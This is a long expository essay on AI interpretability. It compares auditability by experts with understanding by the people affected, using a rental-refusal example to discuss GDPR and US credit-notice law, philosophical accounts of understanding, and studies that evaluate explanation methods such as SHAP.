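This gives an official access to material that the affected person may never see. However, the official's task is to balance interests, and the Court didn't expressly require anyone to test the explanation against the model. Data protection authorities could run that test, because the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need for their work. The person has a separate right to check that their own data are correct, which would help the applicant for whom a clerk typed 2,300 instead of 3,200.

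### Applying the ruling to the flat

The GDPR right would probably cover the rental refusal in the EU if the software decides alone, because losing a flat is at least as serious as losing a phone contract. The right could also apply if a separate company supplies the score and the landlord formally decides. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score counts as an automated decision if its user "draws strongly" on it. The right is less certain to apply if an employee weighs the score against references and often overrules it.

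The landlord's original letter would probably be inadequate, because it omits income. A better letter would read: "We used your rental history and your income compared with the rent. We would have accepted you with ten months of rental history, or for a flat at 833 a month or less." It contains no algebra, and the applicant could act on it that day.

It is less clear whether the equation alone would meet the legal requirement. The Court rejected complex formulas, and this one has only two inputs. But the information must also be in plain language, so the points card would be safer.

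### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of the regulation requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but does not specify how many.

The reasons a lender gives an applicant have to be specific. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

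The reasons also have to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Compliance Alliance quotes the rule. The CFPB applied this rule to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). Lenders that use complex models can't tick reasons on the CFPB's sample form unless those reasons accurately identify why they refused the applicant. The CFPB has since archived the circular, but the duty comes from Regulation B itself.

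An accurate list of factors doesn't settle which ones are the principal reasons. The official interpretation accepts several ways of choosing them from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who only just passed. As with SHAP values, the choice can change the main reason. Suppose the rental equation were a credit model:

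| Comparison group | Average history | Average income ÷ rent | Points lost on history | Points lost on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4 years | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 3 months | 2.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Two lenders using the same model could therefore give the same person different main reasons, one citing rental history and the other income, and both could comply with the law.

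These rules would probably not apply to the rental refusal, because they cover credit, which means a right to pay later, and tenants usually pay rent in advance. A federal appeals court reached this conclusion about ordinary residential leases in Laramore v. Ritchie Realty (2005). The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a landlord who refuses an applicant because of a screening company's report to notify the applicant and name the company, so that the applicant can check the report for mistakes. That Act wouldn't apply if the landlord ran a private model on the application form alone.

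The two regimes would probably judge the same explanations differently:

| Explanation | GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | Regulation B, if it covered tenancies |
|---|---|---|
| "You have no rental history" | Probably too little, because it omits income | Acceptable if history was the principal reason |
| "Your tenancy-stability index was below threshold" | Fails, because it doesn't identify the data used | Fails, because a low score is not a specific reason |
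| The rental equation alone | Doubtful, because many applicants couldn't read it | Doubtful, because it doesn't pick out a principal reason |
| "You have no rental history", from the model that uses postcode | Fails, because it isn't the logic actually applied | Fails, because history wasn't a factor actually used |

### Accurate reasons and undefined understanding

In the last row, a duty to a non-expert depends on some auditability. The phrases "actually applied" and "actually considered or scored" require the explanation to be faithful to the model, so someone has to find out which factors the model used in that person's case. This takes a minute with the rental equation. With a purchased black box, the company may have to rely on a feature attribution, and if the attribution is wrong, the company could send a false notice in good faith. Article 86 of the AI Act has no equivalent wording,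 although it would be odd to call a false explanation "meaningful".

The law is much vaguer about how well recipients must understand an explanation. None of these rules sets a minimum level of understanding or requires companies to test comprehension, for example by asking recipients to predict other decisions. Regulation B does the least to ensure understanding, since a notice that reads only "length of residence" can comply even if the reader can't tell whether the period was too short or what would be long enough.

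According to the Court of Justice, people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision so that they can give their point of view and contest it. An explanation that leaves them unable to object to anything specific would therefore be hard to defend. The ruling requires that "the data subject can understand" but doesn't specify whether this means a typical person or the individual who asked. The GDPR's rule on clear language singles out only children for particular care. The student who has only lived in a university hall could find even the improved letter unclear, and it is uncertain whether the landlord would then have to explain further.

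## Whether either kind of interpretability depends on the other

A landlord who owes applicants accurate reasons in plain language needs some way to explain the model's decisions in a letter. This would be easier if auditability guaranteed lay understanding, because applicants could then understand any model that experts can audit. But if lay understanding required auditability, nobody could understand a refusal by a model that experts can't audit, which would be a serious problem.

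Someone might ask "why did the system refuse this application?" about a system that uses the rental equation or about one that uses a hypothetical large network nobody can read.

| | The applicant understands the refusal | The applicant doesn't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **An auditor can inspect the reasons** | The equation, with a letter that names both factors and says what would have been enough | The equation, printed in the letter without comment |
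| **No auditor can inspect the reasons** | The network, with a letter listing changes that the landlord tried out and found to reverse the decision | The network, with the letter about a "tenancy-stability index" |

All four combinations are possible, so neither kind of interpretability guarantees the other. But lay understanding might still come mostly from auditability, and a sceptic could deny that the applicant in the bottom left cell really understands the refusal.

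### From a readable model to an applicant who understands

People who expect auditability to take care of lay understanding are relying on an argument like this:

1. If auditors can read a model, there is a true account of each decision.
2. Someone can put that account simply.
3. The people who receive the simple version will grasp it.
4. So an auditable model gives people lay understanding.

There is a true explanation of a network's output even when nobody can read the network, as Erasmus and colleagues argue. One of their examples is a network that assesses breast tissue in mammograms. The label it gives an image follows logically from its weights, its structure and the numbers that make up the image. On a standard philosophical view, deducing an event from laws and facts is one way to explain it.

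Whether someone can put the account simply is an empirical question whose answer varies by model. Erasmus and colleagues note that a decision tree can approximate a neural network as closely as anyone likes. But in practice, converting a useful network tends to produce a very large tree, and cutting the tree down makes it less accurate.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes a dilemma for anyone who writes a simplified explanation for lay people. The explanation can mislead readers if it doesn't say what it leaves out, but listing the omissions may overload them, which the simplification was meant to prevent. The dilemma is worse for more complex models. The landlord can repair the original letter by adding a sentence about income, but with 300 interacting inputs, a list of everything the letter omits would be useless to most tenants. Räz suggests that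 an expert could guide each person through the gaps that matter for their purposes, but this costs much more than a standard letter.

Whether people will grasp a simple account is also an empirical question, and often they don't. In the experiments on apartment prices, a two-feature formula helped people predict the model's output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Erasmus and colleagues add that someone can understand one description but not an equivalent one, just as they may understand a sentence in English but not its translation. A tenant who can use the points card may not understand the equation, although the two are mathematically equivalent.

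People can also understand a true, simple account and still draw the wrong conclusion. Broniatowski describes a readable model of risk in pneumonia patients, in which having asthma lowers the predicted risk. The prediction is lower because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without that treatment, their risk would be much higher. The model doesn't contain this information, so a patient with asthma could understand it perfectly and still easily take the prediction as good news.

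The argument also assumes that somebody will write the simple version. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, point out that a lender may fear that applicants will game a system they understand well. Auditability gives an honest landlord something true to put in the letter, but the landlord still has to choose what to include, write it clearly and check that applicants understand it.

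### Whether people can understand a system that nobody can read

The opposite argument makes auditability a condition of lay understanding:

1. People understand a decision only if their account of it is true of the model.
2. They also need a justification for that account, so somebody has to establish that it is true.
3. Only inspecting the model's internals can establish this.
4. So lay understanding requires auditability.

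*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) reports broad agreement among philosophers that understanding involves a justification and is more than a feeling of "aha!". An applicant who only guesses why the landlord refused them does not understand the refusal, even if the guess is correct.

The claim about inspection is much weaker, because testing a system's behaviour can also establish what an output depends on. Fleisher uses the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first changes the second while everything else is held fixed. Software suits this kind of experiment well because a tester can submit the same application twice with only the rent changed, whereas nobody can return a human landlord to exactly the same state of mind and ask again.

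Suppose a tester can use the rental model only through a web page. The model refuses the original applicant a flat at 1,000 but would accept them for one at 800. The tester can repeatedly try the rent halfway between the highest accepted and the lowest refused, and will find within eight more attempts that the model accepts the applicant at 833 and refuses them at 834. The landlord can truthfully put that in a letter even though no one has seen the equation.

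However, "we would have accepted you at 833" is a safer statement than "we would have accepted you at 833 or less". Tests have established the first directly, but the second also covers rents that the tester hasn't tried, and an unreadable network might do something odd at 650. A computer could try every rent for one applicant, but it couldn't try every combination of 300 inputs.

Some of an applicant's questions may also need evidence from inside the model. Räz distinguishes what people want explained from what the explanation draws on. Applicants mostly want to know about the decision, but the best explanation of it may use the model's parameters or facts about its training. For example, a test can show that an applicant's district affects the result, but it may not show whether the network treats the district as a sign of low income or of ethnicity. That difference would matter a great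 deal to an applicant who wants to complain.

Räz also warns that counterfactual explanations take the model for granted. An applicant who is told "You would have been accepted with one year of rental history" learns what to change about themselves, but not whether the landlord should be using a different model.

### How much truth does understanding need?

The remaining premise is that the account has to be true. Many philosophers would reject this in its strict form, because scientists learn a great deal from models that they know to be false. The usual example is the ideal gas law:

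PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The philosopher Catherine Elgin points out that the law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract each other, and that no such molecules exist. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealization. The more realistic van der Waals equation allows for the molecules' size and attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C, the pressures given by the two equations differ by about 0.4% in a 25-litre container and about 25% in a half-litre one. A student who learns the simpler law understands something real about how gases behave when they aren't highly compressed.

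Fleisher uses this to defend post-hoc methods such as LIME. Critics argue that these methods give only "ersatz understanding", because they explain a black box with a second model that calculates differently and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because the ideal gas law has the same two features. Sullivan (2024) likewise observes in *SIDEs* that science has not traditionally demanded strict truth, and sets out to separate legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations.

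Fleisher gives three signs that a falsehood is an idealization rather than just a mistake: it simplifies the model, it marks some factors as unimportant (for instance by setting their influence to zero), and it removes real influences that would hide the pattern people care about. LIME does the last of these by considering only small changes to a case. It may ignore a factor that would matter if changed enormously, because hearing about a small rise in income is more useful to a loan applicant.

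These signs are easy to apply when the falsehood is harmless. Suppose the rental model also subtracts 0.05 from the score of any application that arrives on a weekend. "Only your rental history and income count" is then false, but it would mislead only the few applicants who miss the threshold by less than 0.05, and believing it does not harm the applicant with a score of −0.5.

But the false letter from the landlord who uses postcodes also simplifies, treats other factors as unimportant and focuses on one pattern. Fleisher accepts that these signs are not conclusive, and says a model also has to succeed in the ordinary ways, such as making accurate predictions. The letter fails that test because it wrongly predicts that a year of renting would help. Someone has to compare the letter with the model to find this out.

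The comparison with physics also fails for tenants, because a tenant who reads that only two factors count will probably believe it. Scientists know roughly where the gas law stops working, and Fleisher assumes a user competent enough to recognise that a zero marking a factor as unimportant is deliberately false. Beisbart and Räz cite a similar point from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, that researchers can use a false model without believing anything false if they know how it goes wrong.

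Fleisher doesn't extend this tolerance to the main reason for a decision. If a lender tells an applicant that their income was too low, Fleisher requires that income was in fact the main reason and that the applicant can understand this. So the lender's letter may simplify the details, but someone must have checked its main claim. For many claims, they can do this without examining the model's internals.

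### Leaving it to the auditors

Perhaps lay people don't need to understand AI systems at all. Most drivers couldn't explain how their brakes work, and they rely on inspectors and mechanics who can. Broniatowski notes that people use software all the time without knowing how it works, and often just assume that its developers built it correctly. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Competent auditors can find out whether a system works properly.
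2. Lay people can tell which auditors to trust.
3. Once a trusted auditor has approved a system, lay people have no use for an understanding of their own.

Auditors can establish the first for the rental equation, but often can't for large networks. The second is harder than it looks, because trust in an auditor should depend on what the auditor examined. A tenant who hears that a model "passed its audit" doesn't know whether anyone checked for racial bias, security holes or arithmetic errors. The tenant needs some lay understanding of the audit to rely on it sensibly.

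The third premise fails when someone has a decision to contest, because an audit examines the whole system rather than that person's case. Suppose an audit correctly finds that a landlord's software handles 99% of applications properly. Out of 10,000 applicants, 100 still get a wrong decision, and the audit doesn't identify them. Even software that works perfectly can refuse someone it should have accepted if a clerk enters their income as 2,300 instead of 3,200. The applicant is best placed to notice the error, but only if they know that income counted and what figure the landlord used.

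A defender of the argument could reply that people can also delegate complaints. In an example from Tomsett and colleagues, a judge consults a risk model and refuses a defendant bail. If the defendant appeals, their lawyers may examine the decision and so become auditors. This helps defendants who have lawyers, but they still have to suspect that something is wrong before asking for an appeal, and know which facts about their lives the lawyers might need.

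The argument works better when people have nothing to contest and little to decide. In another of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios, a driver uses a route-planning app. The driver can reasonably rely on the app's track record and ignore how it chooses routes, since a poor route adds only a few minutes and the driver can see when a road is closed. The rental applicant can't see the mistake in the same way, and has to choose which flats to apply for next.

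### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues' view of interpretation, as turning one explanation into a more understandable one, offers a way to connect the auditor's account with the applicant's. They classify interpretations in three ways:

- **Total or partial.** A total interpretation changes every part of the original explanation, including what it explains. A partial one keeps something fixed, usually the thing it explains.
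- **Global or local.** A local interpretation covers only some of the cases that the original covered.
- **Approximative or isomorphic.** An approximative interpretation comes close to the original. An isomorphic one has the same structure in different terms.

The equation is the original explanation of all the landlord's decisions, and a simpler explanation of one of them is "you were turned down because you have no rental history". This simpler explanation is local because it covers a single refusal, and approximative because it leaves out income. It is also total because it replaces the equation with one fact, the calculation with an implied comparison, and the whole set of decisions with a single decision.

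If the original is the arithmetic for this applicant alone, the sentence is partial and no longer local, because both explanations cover the same single refusal. The points card is global, since it works for every applicant, and isomorphic, since anyone can multiply a score by ten and add 30 to get points, or reverse those steps to convert points back into a score.

On this view, non-experts' understanding depends on another explanation, but not on anyone's ability to audit the model. Even the weights of a network that no one can read count as an explanation, and LIME can approximate that network locally without anyone having understood it.

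The scheme is less helpful for telling a true reason from a false one. Erasmus and colleagues measure an approximation by how closely its outputs match those of the original model. By that measure, the rental-history rule that matched 90% of the postcode model's decisions is quite a good approximation, and a landlord could send it out as an interpretation.

### Different levels of the same system

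Broniatowski's report for NIST treats the two kinds of interpretability as descriptions of one system at different levels of abstraction. The idea comes from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technical experts think about complex systems such as nuclear power plants. Broniatowski applies Rasmussen's five levels to a system that recommends loans, and they fit the rental model just as well.

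| Level | Loan system | Rental system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommend whether to lend | Choose reliable tenants |
| Abstract function | Work out a credit score | Estimate the chance of a successful tenancy |
| General function | Run a deep neural network | Apply the rental equation |
| Physical function | Computation | Computation |
| Physical form | Workstation and data storage | The landlord's laptop |

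Moving down a level explains how something is done, and moving up explains why. For example, applying the equation is how the landlord estimates the chance of success, and estimating that chance is why the landlord applies the equation. Auditors work mostly at the level of the equation or network, while applicants usually care about the levels above it. Broniatowski concludes that a system that helps end users make meaningful decisions may give them less information about its mechanism, and vice versa, at least if those users have no training in data science.

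The hierarchy explains why people can understand one level and not another, and it also shows what the upper levels leave out. If the landlord replaces the equation with the postcode model, the top two rows of the table stay the same, but the reason for the refusal changes. An applicant who knows only that the system estimates the chance of a successful tenancy can't tell which model was used. They need to know at least which information about them counted, and that fact is in the level below.

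Rasmussen's evidence came entirely from technical experts, who often switch between levels when they diagnose a fault. It does not show whether tenants could do the same.

### Different people, different needs

Other researchers would ask who can interpret a system rather than whether it is interpretable. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the idea that a system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks particular knowledge. On this view, many explanations of the same system can be equally legitimate without being equally useful to everyone. In Beisbart and Räz's summary of Zednik's framework, a system's creators mostly ask how it turns inputs into outputs, while the people it affects are more likely to ask why.

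Tomsett and colleagues divide the people involved with a system into six roles and consider whether people in each role need explanations of its outputs or information about its internals and training data.

| Role | In the rental case | Explanations of outputs | Internals and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Software company | Yes | Yes |
| Operator | Letting agent who enters the details | Yes | Only if needed to ask the system good questions |
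| Executor | Landlord who decides | Yes | Unlikely to matter much |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Yes | In some cases |
| Data-subject | Past tenant whose record helped train the model | No | Yes |
| Examiner | Regulator | Yes | Yes |

Past tenants don't fully belong to either of the two usual audiences. They are lay people, but they never see the system's outputs, so a clear letter to applicants doesn't help them. They may want to know how their records affect other people's applications, or whether deleting a record would change anything. If the landlord uses a neural network, deleting a record has no effect until somebody retrains the model.

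The regulator needs the applicants' letters as well as the model. Tomsett and colleagues argue that if an examiner regenerates an explanation later, it should be identical to the one given with the original decision. Otherwise the examiner would be checking a letter that no applicant received.

Roles are only a rough guide to what an individual needs. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises frameworks of this kind for confusing people's expertise with their needs and for treating roles as fairly static. An auditor who knows little about machine learning may still want the case-level detail that engineers use for debugging. People also change roles. CK, the customer whom the Austrian phone company turned down, began as someone affected by a decision and ended up in a court case over access to the formula.

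### One concept or two?

Accounts of interpretability based on roles can make the two kinds look like one. Fleisher defines a model as interpretable for a person if that person can understand it well enough. Under this definition, auditability and lay understanding would differ only in who understands the model, auditors or everyone else.

Pluralists reply that these are separate concepts that happen to share a word, and there are at least two good reasons to agree. First, an auditor can get a checkable answer without much understanding, as when a short program checks the tree of 10,000 nodes. Second, lay understanding includes facts that aren't in the model, such as whether a refusal applies to one flat or to all of the landlord's flats, so an auditor could know every parameter and still not know them.

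Pluralism can go too far, because if every audience and purpose had its own concept of interpretability, a company could always find one that its system satisfied. Räz defends several notions of interpretability but wants to avoid an excessive number, and rejects the idea that recipients can decide what counts as a good explanation. Beisbart and Räz hold that people may reasonably disagree about which aspects of interpretability matter most, but that whether a system has a particular aspect is a matter of fact.

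Räz also argues that any explanation needs a basis in fact and a form that people can grasp, and that meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. The full history of a decision, including all the training data, is entirely factual but far too long for anyone to take in. Auditors can tolerate more length and difficulty than tenants can, so the two groups will often need different explanations. But both explanations are about the same model, so if the auditor's report says that the model uses postcodes and not rental history, and the letter gives rental history as the reason, at least one of them is wrong.

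## Whether one evaluation can cover both

An auditor's report and a letter to an applicant can both describe the same model truthfully and still need different tests. The report has to hold up when a second auditor checks it, while the letter has to help the applicant decide what to do. A single evaluation with one score would make it easier for a regulator to compare products. Researchers have proposed frameworks broad enough for both kinds of test, but combining the results into a single number is much harder to justify.

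### Real tasks, simplified tasks and formal measures

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels, according to whether people take part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with a tool meant to help them do so, and the evaluator compares their results with those of doctors using explanations written by other people. In a human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the number of inputs an explanation mentions, as a proxy for quality.

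The levels apply to both kinds of interpretability, as some examples show:

| Level | Auditability | Lay understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, real task | An inspector looks for discrimination in the landlord's live system | Applicants use their letters to choose which flats to apply for |
| People, simplified task | Auditors look for a fault that researchers planted | Volunteers predict decisions about invented applicants |
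| Formal measure, no people | How much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces | How many factors the letter mentions |

Formal measures are cheap, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. For example, a researcher who shortens decision trees can claim to have made them more interpretable only if someone has shown that people understand shorter trees better. They make exceptions for methods that are still immature and for cases where experiments with people would be unethical.

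Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large table, with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, to find out which proxies work for which tasks. One cell might record how much a very shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Statistical methods could then look for factors that tasks share, such as how long the user has to read the explanation, and predict which method would suit a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that the table would be expensive, since filling each cell takes an experiment in a real setting.

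### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract containing a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". After removing 16 that were off topic, the researchers read the other 237 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

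The true share is probably higher, because the search paired words such as "human" and "user" with "test", "trial" or "interview", but not with "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which only about one in five evaluated explanations with users.

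Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and many tests measured little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable. Even a good test of one explanation wouldn't meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition, because validating a formal measure means comparing its scores with people's results across several explanations. Such comparisons must be even rarer than good tests of a single explanation.

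All nine practitioners interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026) nevertheless said that automated judges and metrics were becoming a popular way to measure the quality of explanations. One said that the most important issue was "making sense of the score".

### Eight versions of one method

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, made the comparison that most researchers skip. Several of the team work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They tested eight versions of Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. The versions differ in what they substitute for an input they leave out.

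Like the choice of comparison group, this can greatly change an explanation. In the earlier comparison with the average applicant, the rejected applicant lost 2.4 points on rental history and 0.5 on income. One of the eight versions replaces missing inputs with zero, which would give rental history a contribution of 0.6 × (0 − 0) = 0 and income a contribution of 1.0 × (2.5 − 0) = 2.5. The explanation would attribute none of the rejection to rental history, although one year of it would have reversed the decision.

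One common formal measure is sparsity, which is how far an explanation concentrates on a few inputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated it like this:

sparsity ratio = Σ|φ| / √(Σφ²)

Here φ is an input's contribution, and a lower ratio means a sparser explanation. The ratio is 2.9 / 2.45, or about 1.18, for the comparison with the average applicant. For the version that uses zeros, it is 2.5 / 2.5 = 1, the best possible result, although that explanation would be less useful to the applicant.

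They also measured faithfulness with two erasure tests. A deletion score records how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the evaluator removes the highest-ranked inputs, and an insertion score records how quickly it becomes confident again as the evaluator puts them back.

Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, one of which contained real card payments. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but 18 rated their own knowledge of machine learning as high, so the group resembled neither typical auditors nor typical lay readers. They saw a risk score, a chart of the four largest contributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", though some cases had no explanation. They decided whether each case was risky, then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

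The table covers five of the eight versions. The sparsity rank is an average across datasets and models. A lower rank means a sparser explanation, and a higher insertion score means a more faithful one. The last three columns give odds ratios, so 1.52 means 52% higher odds. The clarity ratios are relative to the average explanation, and the confidence and accuracy ratios are relative to no explanation.

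| What replaces a missing input | Sparsity rank | Insertion score | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a chosen range of outputs | 2.15 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Zero | 3.97 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values drawn separately for each input | 4.98 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| A case with a different result | 5.17 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from similar cases | 5.68 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

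The two sparsest versions had the best insertion scores, and the version that uses zeros had the best deletion score of all eight. Participants found the two sparsest versions the least clear. The version they found clearest had one of the two lowest insertion scores. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed individual cases, controlling for each case's difficulty and for participants' experience, none of the formal measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

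The experiment put sparsity at a disadvantage. Sparse explanations are supposed to help by giving people less to read, but the chart showed four inputs regardless of how many the explanation used.

No version reliably made people's decisions more accurate, although several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the result for the version that uses zeros would be compatible with accuracy anywhere from about 74% to 86%. If the explanations made little difference to accuracy, there was also little for the formal scores to predict. The study is good evidence that these scores don't track how clear people find an explanation, but it can't show whether the scores would identify an explanation that improves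 decisions.

Sparsity, faithfulness and clarity often moved in opposite directions across these eight versions, so if they were combined into one score, the highest-scoring version would depend on how the three were weighted.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automated metrics for counterfactual explanations matched people's ratings only weakly. Combining several metrics did not reliably improve the match, and adding metrics often made it worse. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in different orders. To measure faithfulness, an evaluator has to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the results.

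### Tracing a letter back to its evidence

The General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE), which Zhong proposed in October 2026, describes how an analyst turns evidence into an explanation for a recipient, but it doesn't score the explanation. The analyst draws evidence from the data, the model and its outputs, runs further analyses if necessary, and selects what to tell the recipient. The recipient then interprets the explanation using their own knowledge, and may not understand it as the analyst intended.

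Each claim gets its own record. For the improved letter to the rental applicant, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model accepts this applicant at a rent of 833 and refuses them at 834 |
| Source | The model's outputs |
| Operation | Repeated tests that changed only the rent |
| Scope | This applicant and this version of the model |
| Assumption | The landlord recorded the applicant's income correctly |
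| Limitation | Nobody tested every lower rent |

A full record also lists any earlier claims that this one relies on. If necessary evidence is missing, such as a check on whether the landlord has any flats at 833, the analyst has to mark the gap as unresolved. The person or program that writes the letter may select and reword recorded claims but not add new ones, so a language model drafting it couldn't add a reason of its own.

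This serves both audiences with different documents. The applicant reads one sentence, and an auditor can trace it back to the tests that support it. The landlord who sends the false letter about rental history could not honestly fill in the "source" field.

An explanation can be bad even if its record is complete. Zhong says that GFGE does not establish whether an explanation is faithful or whether anyone understands it. An analyst could record every step of a circuit analysis that another analyst would have done differently, and an applicant could misread a sentence whose record is complete. It is also unclear whether two people would fill in the records the same way. Zhong was the only coder when trying GFGE on three outside methods, and recommends testing it with at least two independent coders and methods they don't already know.

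### Judging explanations by the decisions they enable

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (May 2026), Orgad and colleagues call a piece of interpretability research actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability research. They rate it on how concretely it specifies the action and how good the evidence is that the action works.

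The same standard applies to everyone, but different people need different outputs. An end user deciding whether to override a system needs a reason in everyday terms, while an auditor enforcing a rule needs a summary of the whole system. For research that changes models, Orgad and colleagues want comparisons with simpler approaches, such as rewording the prompt. For explanations that people use, they want evidence that users do their task better, understand the explanation and get a consistent one each time. The standard is hard to meet even for researchers who accept it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

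An evaluator who applies this standard to recipients has to know which actions to look for. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about how they would use an AI system that recommended drug doses or course placements. They used the interviews to compile a catalogue of 60 actions and the 12 kinds of information that support them. A developer can use the catalogue to predict what people will do with each part of an explanation, and then check whether they do it. The landlord might predict that applicants who learn the highest acceptable rent will look for cheaper flats.

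However, the interviewees were describing what they would do with a mock-up, and some of the actions are only changes of belief. When asked what they would do with information about a model's variables, one doctor couldn't name anything beyond trusting the application more. If extra trust counts as an action, the letter about a "tenancy-stability index" could pass the test.

Users' decisions are also an incomplete guide to whether an explanation is true. Users can make better decisions with an explanation that misrepresents the model, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation. Orgad and colleagues recognise that faithfulness and understandability are separate and list criteria for each. But they note that researchers often assess understandability for non-experts by asking whether an explanation seems coherent and reasonable, and a false letter can easily seem both.

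Some useful explanations don't change any decision. An applicant may fully understand a refusal and still be unable to afford another flat, and an audit may confirm that a model is sound without changing anything. People may also disagree about which decisions are worth enabling. A landlord, for example, might be pleased with a letter that discourages complaints.

### From the model to the statement to the reader

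Neither framework measures how much of the truth about a model reaches the reader. An evaluator could do so by measuring how much of that truth a plain statement captures and how much of the statement the reader understands. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and a plain statement describes how it decides. In 100 test cases, the statement implies the model's actual answer in 90. Readers apply the statement correctly, predicting the answer it implies, in 80. How often do they predict the model's actual answer?

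It depends on where the errors fall. Because there are only two possible answers, a reader who misapplies the statement in a case where the statement is wrong will get the model's answer right. If b is the number of cases with both errors, then:

correct predictions = (100 − 10 − 20 + b) + b = 70 + 2b

The part in brackets counts the cases with no error, and the final b counts the cases where two errors cancel out.

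| How the errors overlap | b | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 0 | 70 |
| They are independent | 2 | 74 |
| Readers misapply the statement in every case where it is wrong | 10 | 90 |

An error in the statement and a reader's error in applying it can cancel out, and the reader may have a good reason for the second error. Suppose the statement says that the landlord accepts anyone who has rented before. A reader considers an applicant who has rented for a year but whose income is only 1.5 times the rent, doubts that any landlord would accept them, and predicts a refusal. The rental model does refuse this applicant, so the reader's prediction is correct even though they misapplied the statement.

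The evaluator can't calculate the readers' success from the 90 and the 80 alone, because anything from 70 to 90 is possible. Nor can the evaluator identify the cause of the errors from the final score. Readers would also score 74 if the statement were perfect and they applied it correctly in 74 cases, or if they applied it perfectly and the statement matched the model in 74. A clearer letter would help the first group of readers, and a more accurate one would help the second. One set of test cases can supply all the figures if the evaluator records the model's answer, the answer the statement implies and the reader's prediction for each case.

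If the errors are independent, a statement that matched the model in all 100 cases would raise the number of correct predictions from 74 to 80. But if readers applied the statement correctly only half the time, they would make 50 correct predictions no matter how accurate the statement was.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the accuracy of an explanation affects its readers. In the study, 200 people with university degrees saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Lines in one class had a peak at a particular place, and lines in the other had a dip there, but random peaks and dips elsewhere made the important one hard to spot. As an explanation, coloured shading marked the part of each line that the AI had supposedly used. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more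 without feedback. The researchers varied the explanation's accuracy by changing how much of the shading fell on the peak or dip that determined the class.

| Shading in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

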